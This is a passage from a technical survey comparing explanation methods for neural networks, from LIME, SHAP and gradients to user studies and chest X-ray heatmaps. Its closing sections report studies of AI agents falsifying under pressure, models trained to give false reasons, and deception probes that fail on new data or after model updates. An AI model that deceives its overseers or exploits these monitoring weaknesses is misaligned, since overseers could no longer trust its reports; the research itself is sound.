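Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in a small, simple network won't give faithful results in a large one, and Zhong and colleagues reason similarly about their planted rules. This holds only if the failure comes from the method and not from how the researchers built the test. Plain attribution patching did poorly on the InterpBench models, which have unusually small gradients, but nearly matched the best method on GPT-2 small.

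Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar" for a method. Success carries over less well from built-in mechanisms, which lack some of the features that make learned ones difficult to explain. For example, GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when researchers remove its name movers. The InterpBench training penalises such backups, because they would restore the original answer after an intervention that should have changed it. A method could therefore pass on InterpBench and still miss the backups in GPT-2.

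The results are more convincing when they hold across networks built in different ways, since a flaw in one construction is unlikely to recur in the others. Averaging gradients along a path worked well on InterpBench's trained circuits and, when judged by intervention, on the ordinary models in MIB. RelP identified the planted fields in Pando and predicted the effects of activation patching in ordinary models. Both methods are therefore reasonable ways to choose which inputs or components to test in a network that learned its own mechanism, but interventions are still needed to establish what those components do.

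## Comparison with model-agnostic methods

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP explain a network without using its gradients or activations. All three remove parts of the input, run the network on what is left and compare the outputs. They differ in which parts they remove together and in how they turn the outputs into scores.

### Occlusion

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus applied occlusion to image classifiers in 2014. The procedure is:

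1. Run the network on the input and record the output.
2. Replace one feature, such as a word or a square patch of pixels, with a reference value such as black.
3. Run the network again. The feature's score is the amount by which the output fell.
4. Restore the feature and repeat for the next one.

For the two-pixel image (2, 1), the cat logit is 3. It falls to −3 without the first pixel and rises to 8 without the second, so the pixels' removal scores are 6 and −5. The input gradient gave the second pixel +1. Both scores for the second pixel are correct, because brightening it slightly raises the logit and so does removing it completely.

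For min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) at (1, 1), occlusion gives both inputs a score of zero, since the output stays at 1 when either one is missing.

### LIME

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in 2016. It removes features in random combinations:

1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or regions of an image.
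2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off.
3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually linear, that predicts the network's output from which parts are on. Its coefficients are the scores.

The fitted model *g* minimises the average of π(*x*, *a*)[*f*(*a*) − *g*(*a*)]² plus a penalty for complexity, where *f* is the network, *a* is a copy and π(*x*, *a*) is the weight of that copy.

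Two inputs give four possible copies. For min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) at (1, 1), the output is 1 for three of them and 0 when both inputs are off. Suppose that each input switched off halves a copy's weight. Let each *z* be 1 if its input is on and 0 if it is off. The best linear fit is then 0.44 + 0.33*z*₁ + 0.33*z*₂, so LIME gives each input 0.33.

That number depends on how the copies are weighted. If switching off an input multiplies a copy's weight by *w*, each score is *w*/(1 + *w*). The score approaches 0, the score occlusion gives, as *w* approaches 0 and only the closest copies count. It is 0.5 when all four copies have equal weight.

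### SHAP

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, which treats features as players joining a team one at a time. A feature's score is the average change in the model's output when that feature joins, over every possible order.

For min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) at (1, 1), the input added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second leaves it unchanged. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is 0.5.

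For the two-pixel image, the cat logit is −2 when the image is black. Adding the first pixel raises the logit by 10, and then adding the second lowers it by 5. In the other order, the second pixel lowers it by 1 and the first then raises it by 6. The average contributions are 8 for the first pixel and −3 for the second. They add up to 5, the same total that integrated gradients divides into 4.67 and 0.33. So two complete methods with the same baseline can give the same pixel scores with opposite signs.

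The general formula for *d* features is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over every group of features without *i*, |*S*| is the group's size, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only that group is present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With 20 features there are already over a million groups. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore samples groups and fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

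The network can't run with a feature missing, so somebody has to choose how to define *v*(*S*). Sarpong and Commey say this is often the most consequential choice in the method. One option is to fill in the missing features with values from the data, chosen without regard to the features that are present. Another is to average the output only over cases that match the features that are present.

Suppose a network outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂, but the two inputs are always equal in the data and average zero. At (1, 1), the first option correctly gives *x*₁ the whole score of 1, but it runs the network on pairs such as (1, 0) that never occur. The second option avoids such pairs but gives each input 0.5, because knowing that *x*₂ is 1 implies that *x*₁ is 1 too, so *x*₂ alone appears to produce the full output. The two options are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent.

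### When SmoothGrad and LIME agree

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad, a gradient method, and a version of LIME, a query method, give the same scores when they use the same noise and enough noisy copies of the input. This version of LIME is for continuous features. It adds normally distributed noise to the input instead of switching parts off, gives every copy the same weight, and has no penalty for complexity.

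The proof is short for a single input *x* and noise with variance *σ*²:

- The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. So LIME's score is cov(*a*, *f*(*a*))/*σ*², where *a* is a noisy copy.
- SmoothGrad's score is the average slope, ∫ *f*′(*a*)*p*(*a*) d*a*, where *p* is the bell curve centred on *x*. Integration by parts turns this into −∫ *f*(*a*)*p*′(*a*) d*a*.
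- The slope of a bell curve is *p*′(*a*) = −(*a* − *x*)*p*(*a*)/*σ*². Substituting this gives ∫ *f*(*a*)(*a* − *x*)*p*(*a*) d*a*/*σ*², which is again cov(*a*, *f*(*a*))/*σ*².

In the two-pixel network, the average gradient at (3, 1) under modest noise was (4, −3). Someone without access to the gradient could get the same two values by fitting a plane to the network's outputs.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but integration by parts fails if the output jumps. For example, a model that outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it has zero gradient wherever the gradient exists, so SmoothGrad gives zero. LIME's slope is about 0.40 when the noise is centred on the threshold with standard deviation 1. This problem doesn't affect ReLU networks, which are continuous, but it does affect decision trees, whose output changes only in jumps.

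SmoothGrad and LIME also need different numbers of samples. A backward pass returns a slope for every feature, while a query returns one number. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues derive, SmoothGrad's sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of features, and LIME's grows with the number of features times that logarithm. With a 5% chance of failure and all else equal, going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies SmoothGrad's bound by about 1.9 and LIME's by about 190. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than these bounds, and SmoothGrad still converged faster.

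### Eight methods as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends the idea to eight methods and shows that each approximates the network with a linear model near the input. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs they consider, and in their loss, which determines what the linear model has to match. The last column gives each method's result for min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero.

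| Method | Neighbourhood | The linear model matches | Score for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small noise | Slopes | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Noise, here with standard deviation 0.5 | Slopes | 0.08 |
| Continuous LIME | The same noise | Outputs | 0.08 |
| Gradient times input | Slightly dimmed copies of the input | Slopes | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Every dimmed copy, down to black | Slopes | 0.50 |
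| Occlusion | One feature removed | Outputs | 0 |
| LIME | Random groups removed, nearer copies count more | Outputs | 0.33 |
| KernelSHAP | Random groups removed, with Shapley weights | Outputs | 0.50 |

They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the best linear model's worst error over all inputs. The proof finds an input where the explanation fails and builds a neighbourhood containing that input.

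On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), for example, the output of min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) rises to 1 by the halfway point and then stays flat. Even the best linear explanation is off by 0.25 somewhere on this line. The plain gradient at (1, 1) implies a constant output of 1, which is correct on the second half of the line but off by 1 at (0, 0).

This helps explain why methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A low correlation doesn't mean that either explanation is wrong, since the two may describe different neighbourhoods.

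Whether a score describes tiny changes, moderate noise or complete removal depends on the choice of neighbourhood and has little to do with whether the method looks inside the model. In the table, the plain gradient is further from integrated gradients than SmoothGrad is from continuous LIME. The two families differ mainly in the access and computation they need, whether they work on models with jumps, and whether they can describe hidden layers. Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation from their framework. Probes don't fit it either, because they predict a property of the input rather than the model's output.

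### Access and the number of runs

LIME and SHAP need only a model's outputs, but they work by comparing scores across different inputs. If a chatbot returns only text, the user has to estimate each score by repeating the question many times and counting the answers.

The method that Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) developed in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* needs the model's probabilities for the tokens of both the prompt and the response. They note that these are easy to obtain when running a model locally, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. So a "model-agnostic" method may still need more than the text a model produces.

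The next table compares how many model runs each method needs for a 224 × 224 image cut into 196 patches. It counts a forward and backward pass together as three runs, the upper end of the typical range. The sample sizes for LIME and KernelSHAP are illustrative.

| Method | Setting | Equivalent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | One forward and backward pass | 3 |
| SmoothGrad or integrated gradients | 50 copies or steps | 150 |
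| Occlusion | Each patch once, plus the original | 197 |
| LIME | 1,000 random copies | 1,000 |
| KernelSHAP | 2,000 sampled groups | 2,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | Every group of patches | 2¹⁹⁶, or about 10⁵⁹ |

Scoring single pixels would take 50,177 runs with occlusion but still only 3 with the saliency map. The order partly reverses for a ten-word sentence, where occlusion takes 11 runs, fewer than integrated gradients, and even exact Shapley values take only 1,024.

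The computation that explanation methods require limits what researchers can study in language models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compares the words that influence a model's answer with those that influence its explanation of that answer. Earlier work made this comparison with SHAP on only about 100 examples. A version based on LIME made tens of thousands feasible, and a form of integrated gradients required less computation than SHAP but more than LIME.

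Query methods have an advantage on models without useful gradients. Suppose a bank's model approves any applicant who earns over 30,000. The gradient is zero for somebody earning 29,000, but replacing their income with the average, 40,000, changes the decision. Query methods also have the advantage on systems that combine a neural network with a search engine or hand-written rules, since a gradient can't pass through those parts.

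### Stability

Model-agnostic and gradient-based explanations are unstable for different reasons. LIME and KernelSHAP draw random samples, so two explanations of the same input can differ. A plain gradient is essentially the same every time for a given input, but it can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs.

Larger samples reduce the first problem, and a wider neighbourhood reduces the second. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the explanations from SmoothGrad and continuous LIME can't change faster than a limit proportional to the network's largest gradient divided by the standard deviation of the noise. This guarantee doesn't cover standard LIME, which switches features on and off.

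*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared integrated gradients with a form of KernelSHAP on DistilBERT, a small language model, classifying film reviews. Integrated gradients gave steadier scores, while the SHAP scores varied between runs and with the choice of background data. The comparison covered only one model and relied mostly on inspection. Kancharla also judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words seemed likely to matter, which is closer to a test of plausibility.

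### An objection to both families

In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argued that neither gradients nor perturbations can be relied on to explain an ordinarily trained model. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models. In their definition, a faithful attribution has to meet two conditions:

- *Agreement.* The scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when somebody alters the input.
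- *Validity.* The altered inputs are of a kind that the model met in training.

Gradients describe how a model's output responds to infinitesimal changes in its input, but people want to know what would happen if a word were missing or different. The gradient predicts this only if the model is roughly linear between the original input and the changed one. Ordinary training doesn't encourage such linearity, and a user may have no way to tell whether it holds.

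Perturbation methods measure large changes directly but fail on validity because a blank patch or a string of random tokens is unlike the training data. Removal tests can mislead for the same reason.

The dilemma is real, but it doesn't separate the two families neatly. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also run the network on unnatural inputs. A user who can query the model can check a gradient's prediction by changing the input and looking at the output, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. An auditor may also want to know how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

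Perturbation methods can use more realistic replacements as well. Huang and Chan describe ReAGent, which asks a second language model to propose substitutes that fit the sentence. Shilpika and colleagues use the model's own probabilities. Their score for a token is

log [P(response | whole prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown)]

The bottom probability is the average probability of the response over every token in the vocabulary at that position, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token there. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.8 with the actual word and 0.1 with the only other possible word, and the model assigns the other word three times the probability of the actual one. The bottom probability is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275, and the score is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07.

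This is occlusion with plausible replacements, and it has the same drawback as the second version of SHAP above. If the rest of the prompt makes a word certain, that word's score is zero even if the model relies on it heavily. The method also takes a lot of computation, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and a 30-token prompt therefore requires about 1.5 million altered prompts. Restricting the sum to likely tokens would reduce that number.

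### Whether looking inside is more faithful

The evidence doesn't show that methods using a network's gradients or hidden layers are generally better than model-agnostic methods at attributing an output to its inputs. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, both types had mixed results. Plain gradients and the model-agnostic method LIME sometimes did well on tabular data, while integrated gradients and the model-agnostic method SHAP, which their impossibility theorem covers, did poorly. Guided backpropagation needs full access to the network, yet it failed the original randomization tests.

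Shilpika and colleagues compared their query-based score with LIME, occlusion, ReAGent and two gradient methods on six small language models. They measured how well each method's scores predicted the effects of altering the prompt. Their score was better than the others or close to them in most cases. This shows that a method without gradients can be competitive, but it doesn't establish which kind of method is better, because the experiment used only seven prompts and its deletion test replaces tokens, which is also how their score works.

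The same method helped correct a model's output. Llama 3.2 1B gave a muddled answer to a question about a spacecraft's launch date. The word "Passage" introduced the text, and the second half of that word had a negative score. The model preferred the ending of "Sentence". After the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model clearly answered that the year was 1997.

Queries alone can't identify a model's intermediate steps. Li and colleagues had to change a model's internal representation of an Othello board to test whether the model used it.

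Internal access also allows more precise tests of input attributions. Normally, removing a word changes both the information the model receives and the attention weights on the remaining words. Huang and Chan propose an additional test that fixes these weights at their original values, so the result mainly reflects the missing information.

### Asking the model

A language model can also explain its answers in words, which requires only a conversation with it. Unlike a LIME or SHAP explanation, this explanation is itself an output of the model, and it need not match the computation that produced the answer.

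*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers genuine introspection by language models unlikely and argues that for an explanation to be faithful, the model would have to separate making a decision from explaining it. It also criticises the usual tests, which remove the words cited in the explanation and check whether the answer changes. A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the removed words mattered.

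Another test of an explanation is whether it helps somebody predict the model's behaviour. If the explanation for a refused loan is low income, an observer can predict that the model would approve the same applicant with a higher income, and then check. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way on 7,000 altered inputs in health, business and ethics. The models' explanations improved predictions of their behaviour by 11–37% on a normalised scale. They were also more useful than other models' explanations of the same decisions, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that the models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

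However, 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading. Mayne and colleagues also measured prediction, and an explanation can accurately summarise a model's behaviour without describing how the model computes it. In Pando, asking the models for their reasons worked best when they were truthful and slightly hurt when they had learned to give false reasons, so this method depends on the models' honesty.

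Written reasoning raises a similar problem. Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from the reasoning of ten models on six tasks. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 out of 1, but the chosen steps outperformed only 19% of random selections. Comprehensiveness and the comparison with random selections disagreed in 53 cases, and comprehensiveness was the more favourable measure in 49 of them. Removing almost any part of the reasoning disrupted the output, so the high scores were weak evidence of which steps mattered.

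### Models that are interpretable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. An explanation that matched a model everywhere would be as complicated as the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. Rudin also rejected the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate. With well-organised data such as age and number of previous offences, a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a complicated model.

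One reply is that some simple statements about a complex model are exactly true. For example, the input gradient is exact at the point where it is computed, and the error comes from applying it further away. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how a system behaves and justify their decisions. A second reply is that short rule lists don't work on raw images or text. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be tested like any other.

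Madsen, Ismail and colleagues attempted to build an interpretable language model at a useful size. Their model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and learned to fill in masked tokens. The researchers first compiled over 33,000 concepts, such as topics and writing styles, and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. The model then has to express its last hidden state as a sum of three parts:

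*h* = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts have human labels, while the unknown ones, about three times as many, are directions the model learned without labels. Each token's logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, so it can be split exactly into contributions from each concept and the remainder. If "football" contributes 2 to the logit for "goal", deleting that contribution lowers the logit by 2.

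This exactness covers only the final step. The transformer that decides how active each concept should be is as hard to interpret as any other, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable. They report that concepts account for 89% of the logits' total size in the instruction-tuned version, but this includes unknown concepts. If known (labelled) concepts contributed 3 to a logit, unknown ones 4 and the remainder 1, concepts would account for 7/8 of the total, or about 88%, but known concepts would account for only 3/8.

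Integrated gradients attributes the model's outputs to input tokens, using the mask token as the baseline. This is a better baseline than zeros because the model learned to treat a mask as missing information. Only the ends of the path from mask to word are states the model trained on, although the paper describes the whole path this way. The states in between are blends of mask and word, which did not appear in training.

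The table compares the model's average benchmark scores with those of similar-sized open models, all released by early 2025 and trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation.

| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.8 | 48.2–67.3 |
| Instruction-tuned, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 | 27.9–55.4 |

The base version is about 11% below the average, and the instruction-tuned version 26% below. These gaps don't isolate the effect of interpretability, since the models also differ in training data, computation and design. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained much smaller models with and without the concept layer. They conclude that the layer worsens performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. The concept layer takes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4%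 of Steerling-8B, so the smallest models are a poor guide to the largest. A forecast based on the small models put Steerling-8B's loss at 2.61, but the actual loss was somewhat worse, at 2.72.

Building the concepts into the model also didn't guarantee that people could control it through them. After the main training, the researchers tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its hidden states. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the direction was added, and the quality of the text fell. The main training hadn't included such changes, so even the built-in directions failed the validity condition. After further training that included steering, the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Before that further training, naming the concept in the prompt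 expressed it less strongly than steering did (0.91) but produced much better text (1.59).

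## Whether the explanations help people find a model's errors

An explanation may not help the person reading it even if it is faithful to the model, and an unfaithful explanation can make a wrong prediction look trustworthy. Measuring usefulness therefore requires testing how well people perform with explanations, as well as testing the explanations themselves. Barez and colleagues define "explanation utility" as how much more often people predict a model's behaviour correctly with an explanation than without one, and "debugging utility" as how much more often they succeed in fixing its errors. Neither measure depends on how faithful the explanation is. If people predict 60% of outputs correctly without heatmaps and 65% with them, the explanation utility is 5 percentage points.

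### Predicting a classifier from its heatmaps

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people benefit from more accurate heatmaps. The study used curves instead of photographs so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about the objects. Each of 200 participants predicted whether a supposed AI would label a curve A or B. The label depended on one short stretch, where a peak meant A and a valley meant B. Similar peaks and valleys occurred elsewhere by chance, so participants needed the heatmap to find the right stretch.

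The researchers set the labels themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly what the correct heatmap was and could make it partly wrong by shifting it sideways. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then made predictions for 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap between heatmap and correct stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
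| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The difference between the top two rows could be due to chance, but at 70% overlap the heatmaps had lost most of their benefit, even though most of each one was still in the right place. Even with perfectly faithful heatmaps, many participants stayed near 50%, perhaps because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what to look for there. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only in the 100% group, so people with flawed heatmaps were poor judges of how much they had understood.

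In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed 166 technology graduates three photographs from a class, with heatmaps for a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. Participants estimated the network's accuracy on that class, then predicted which of six other photographs it would classify correctly.

| Heatmap | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong answers about single photographs |
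|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM did best, though its lead over guided backpropagation on single photographs was not statistically significant. Participants trusted all three methods about equally. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven automatic measures, including deletion, so those four did not identify the most useful heatmap.

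The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether any of them helped. A ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the test photographs were typical, someone who ignored the heatmaps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about 25% of the time.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which one group saw no explanations and another saw maps of whatever would catch a person's eye in the image, regardless of the classifier. These maps made people worse at predicting the classifier's output than having no explanation.

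### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

One of the main reasons people give for using heatmaps is to find shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a network for diagnosing arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

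The researchers trained networks to rely on a shortcut by adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images of other classes changed the prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time. For normal networks, the figure was below 10%.

Next, they ran both kinds of network on images with the tag and compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The table gives the average similarity, where 1 means identical.

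| Task and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, ignores tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breed, relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breed, ignores tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they also highlight it when the network ignores it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it. For dog breeds, plain gradients even matched the ideal map slightly better for the network that ignored the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

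If the engineer looks only at images without the tag, no map can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and normal networks on such images and concluded that the maps did not clearly reveal the fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favorable conclusion about some explanation methods, but it also compares networks with and without the shortcut. Someone checking a single network usually has no copy without the shortcut to compare it with.

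Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the classifiers. Warning people about possible shortcuts left both medians unchanged. Only the group given both the warning and TCAV scores, which test a named concept directly, rejected the faulty classifiers, with a median rating of 2.

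### When a heatmap does expose a shortcut

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a successful case in which researchers trained a network to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. They put a watermark in the bottom right corner of every photograph and made its transparency depend on the label. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the watermark.

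This was easy because the watermark was visible, compact and always in the same place, far from the mouth, where the real evidence lay. It also appeared in every image that anyone might inspect, and the researchers knew it was there. Even so, the heatmap could show only that the corner mattered. Someone would still have had to work out that the information was in the watermark's transparency, for example by varying the transparency and checking whether the prediction changed.

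The doctor-and-nurse classifier from the Grad-CAM paper is a more natural example because nobody planted its shortcut. There too, the heatmap only gave the researchers a suspicion, which they had to confirm in other ways.

A pattern can be clearer across many images than in one. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks the regions of an image by their typical attribution across a test set, then compares this ranking with that of a network trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex. The two rankings agreed most when the shortcut in the training data was strongest. This method removes the need to judge single heatmaps by eye, but someone still has to suspect that the model uses the attribute and label images for it.

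### Chest X-rays

Doctors often see heatmaps beside a network's diagnosis. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* explains the hope that a doctor could use them to notice when irrelevant areas of the image had influenced the result.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference. A separate group of radiologists marked the same images to show how closely experts agree. A heatmap scored a hit if its highest point fell inside the reference outline.

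Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists', and 66% lower for lung lesions. The heatmaps did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places.

The benchmark measures how well heatmaps locate a finding, not how faithfully they show what the network relied on. The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, yet only 36% of its heatmaps for them scored a hit. It may have recognised the devices from something else in the image, much as a network might recognise trains by their tracks. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the heatmap method is at fault. They also scored heatmaps only for findings that the network had correctly detected, so the benchmark doesn't show whether heatmaps help doctors notice mistakes.

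In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested that more directly. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and applied them to new X-rays from the same hospital, from Stanford and from Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false alarms, so a warning of errors would have been valuable.

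They scored each heatmap by how strongly it concentrates on the chest. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heatmap, the score is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. They measured how well this score separates correct findings from false alarms with the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for their convolutional network with Grad-CAM. Confidence in the table is how far the network's output lies from its decision threshold.

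| Hospital | Heatmap score | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Adding the heatmap score to a confidence-based error detector made no useful difference at the first two hospitals and made the detector worse in Hanoi. Concentrated heatmaps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital, so the detector learned to treat them as a sign of error, but in Hanoi they were associated with fewer errors. LIME and SHAP didn't reliably warn of errors either.

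Chapagai and colleagues suggest this happens because a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which also lies in the chest. Their score is crude, because a radiologist could also notice when a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a lung. They did not test how doctors use the heatmaps.

### Probes as detectors

A probe can find errors without anyone interpreting a picture. Developers train it to detect things such as false statements or harmful requests from a language model's activations, and it raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes need far less computation than a second language model used as a monitor, because the monitored model has already computed the activations.

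A probe can have a high AUROC but a poor detection rate when false alarms have to be rare. Published AUROCs are often high. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a 2025 study of deception probes reported values of 0.96–0.999. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents under pressure. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it detected only 56.8% of the cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

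Suppose those rates applied to 10,000 replies, of which ten contained falsehoods. At the looser threshold, the probe would catch about six of the ten and raise 200 false alarms. At the stricter one, it would catch two and raise 100. The probe could still be useful for choosing which replies a person should check, but not for blocking replies automatically.

### New kinds of data

Probes often do much worse on data unlike their training examples. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes had a perfect AUROC on familiar data. On two new datasets, the best AUROCs were 0.992 and 0.706.

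The difference probably lies in how each dataset defines deception. In the training data and the easier new dataset, honest and deceptive examples contained exactly the same answers, and only the instructions to the model differed. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising an instruction to deceive. In the harder dataset, the answers themselves differed. (Another team's probe scored 0.964 on it with a much larger model, so size may matter too.)

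Success on new topics doesn't rule out this kind of mistake. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject (geography, science or history), and it worked perfectly on the other two. But the paper cautions that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt's template, which was the same for all three.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes for Gemma 3 models failed largely because their training data were too narrow. Probes trained on several styles of text had average AUROCs of 0.979–0.983 on styles that were not in their training data.

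In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained to detect whether a statement was true, using only cases where the model answered honestly, had an AUROC near zero when the model lied. They almost always ranked false statements above true ones, so the information was still present. When a model always answers honestly, "true" and "what the model will answer" are the same label, and a probe can learn either, but the two labels become opposites when the model lies. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive answers reached an AUROC of 1.000.

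Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness, since harmful and innocent questions can use the same words. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on matched pairs of harmful and innocent requests and describes the probes as detecting risk rather than assessing context. It also cites earlier work in which counting short word sequences was competitive with probes.

A threshold can fail even when the scores still rank cases well. If harmless requests have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. A model update that raises every score by 0.5 leaves the AUROC unchanged but increases false alarms to 3.4%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found this pattern after routine updates to real models. Measuring false alarms on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most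 of the damaging updates, while checking the AUROC missed most of them. The chest X-ray classifiers had the same problem at Stanford, where the convolutional network still ranked edema cases well but detected under 1% of them at its old threshold, down from 42%.

### Detecting without explaining

A detector can be accurate even if it relies on a direction that the model doesn't use. In the earlier two-unit network, *h*₂ indicated whether an object was red but had no effect on the output. A detector for red objects could still use *h*₂ and make no mistakes.

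The probe in *AgentDecept* detected signs of falsification in transcripts from Gemini agents without reading Gemini's activations. The researchers replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. The probe therefore can't have found the direction that made Gemini falsify anything, but it can still flag transcripts for a person to check. The same approach could monitor a model whose activations are not available.

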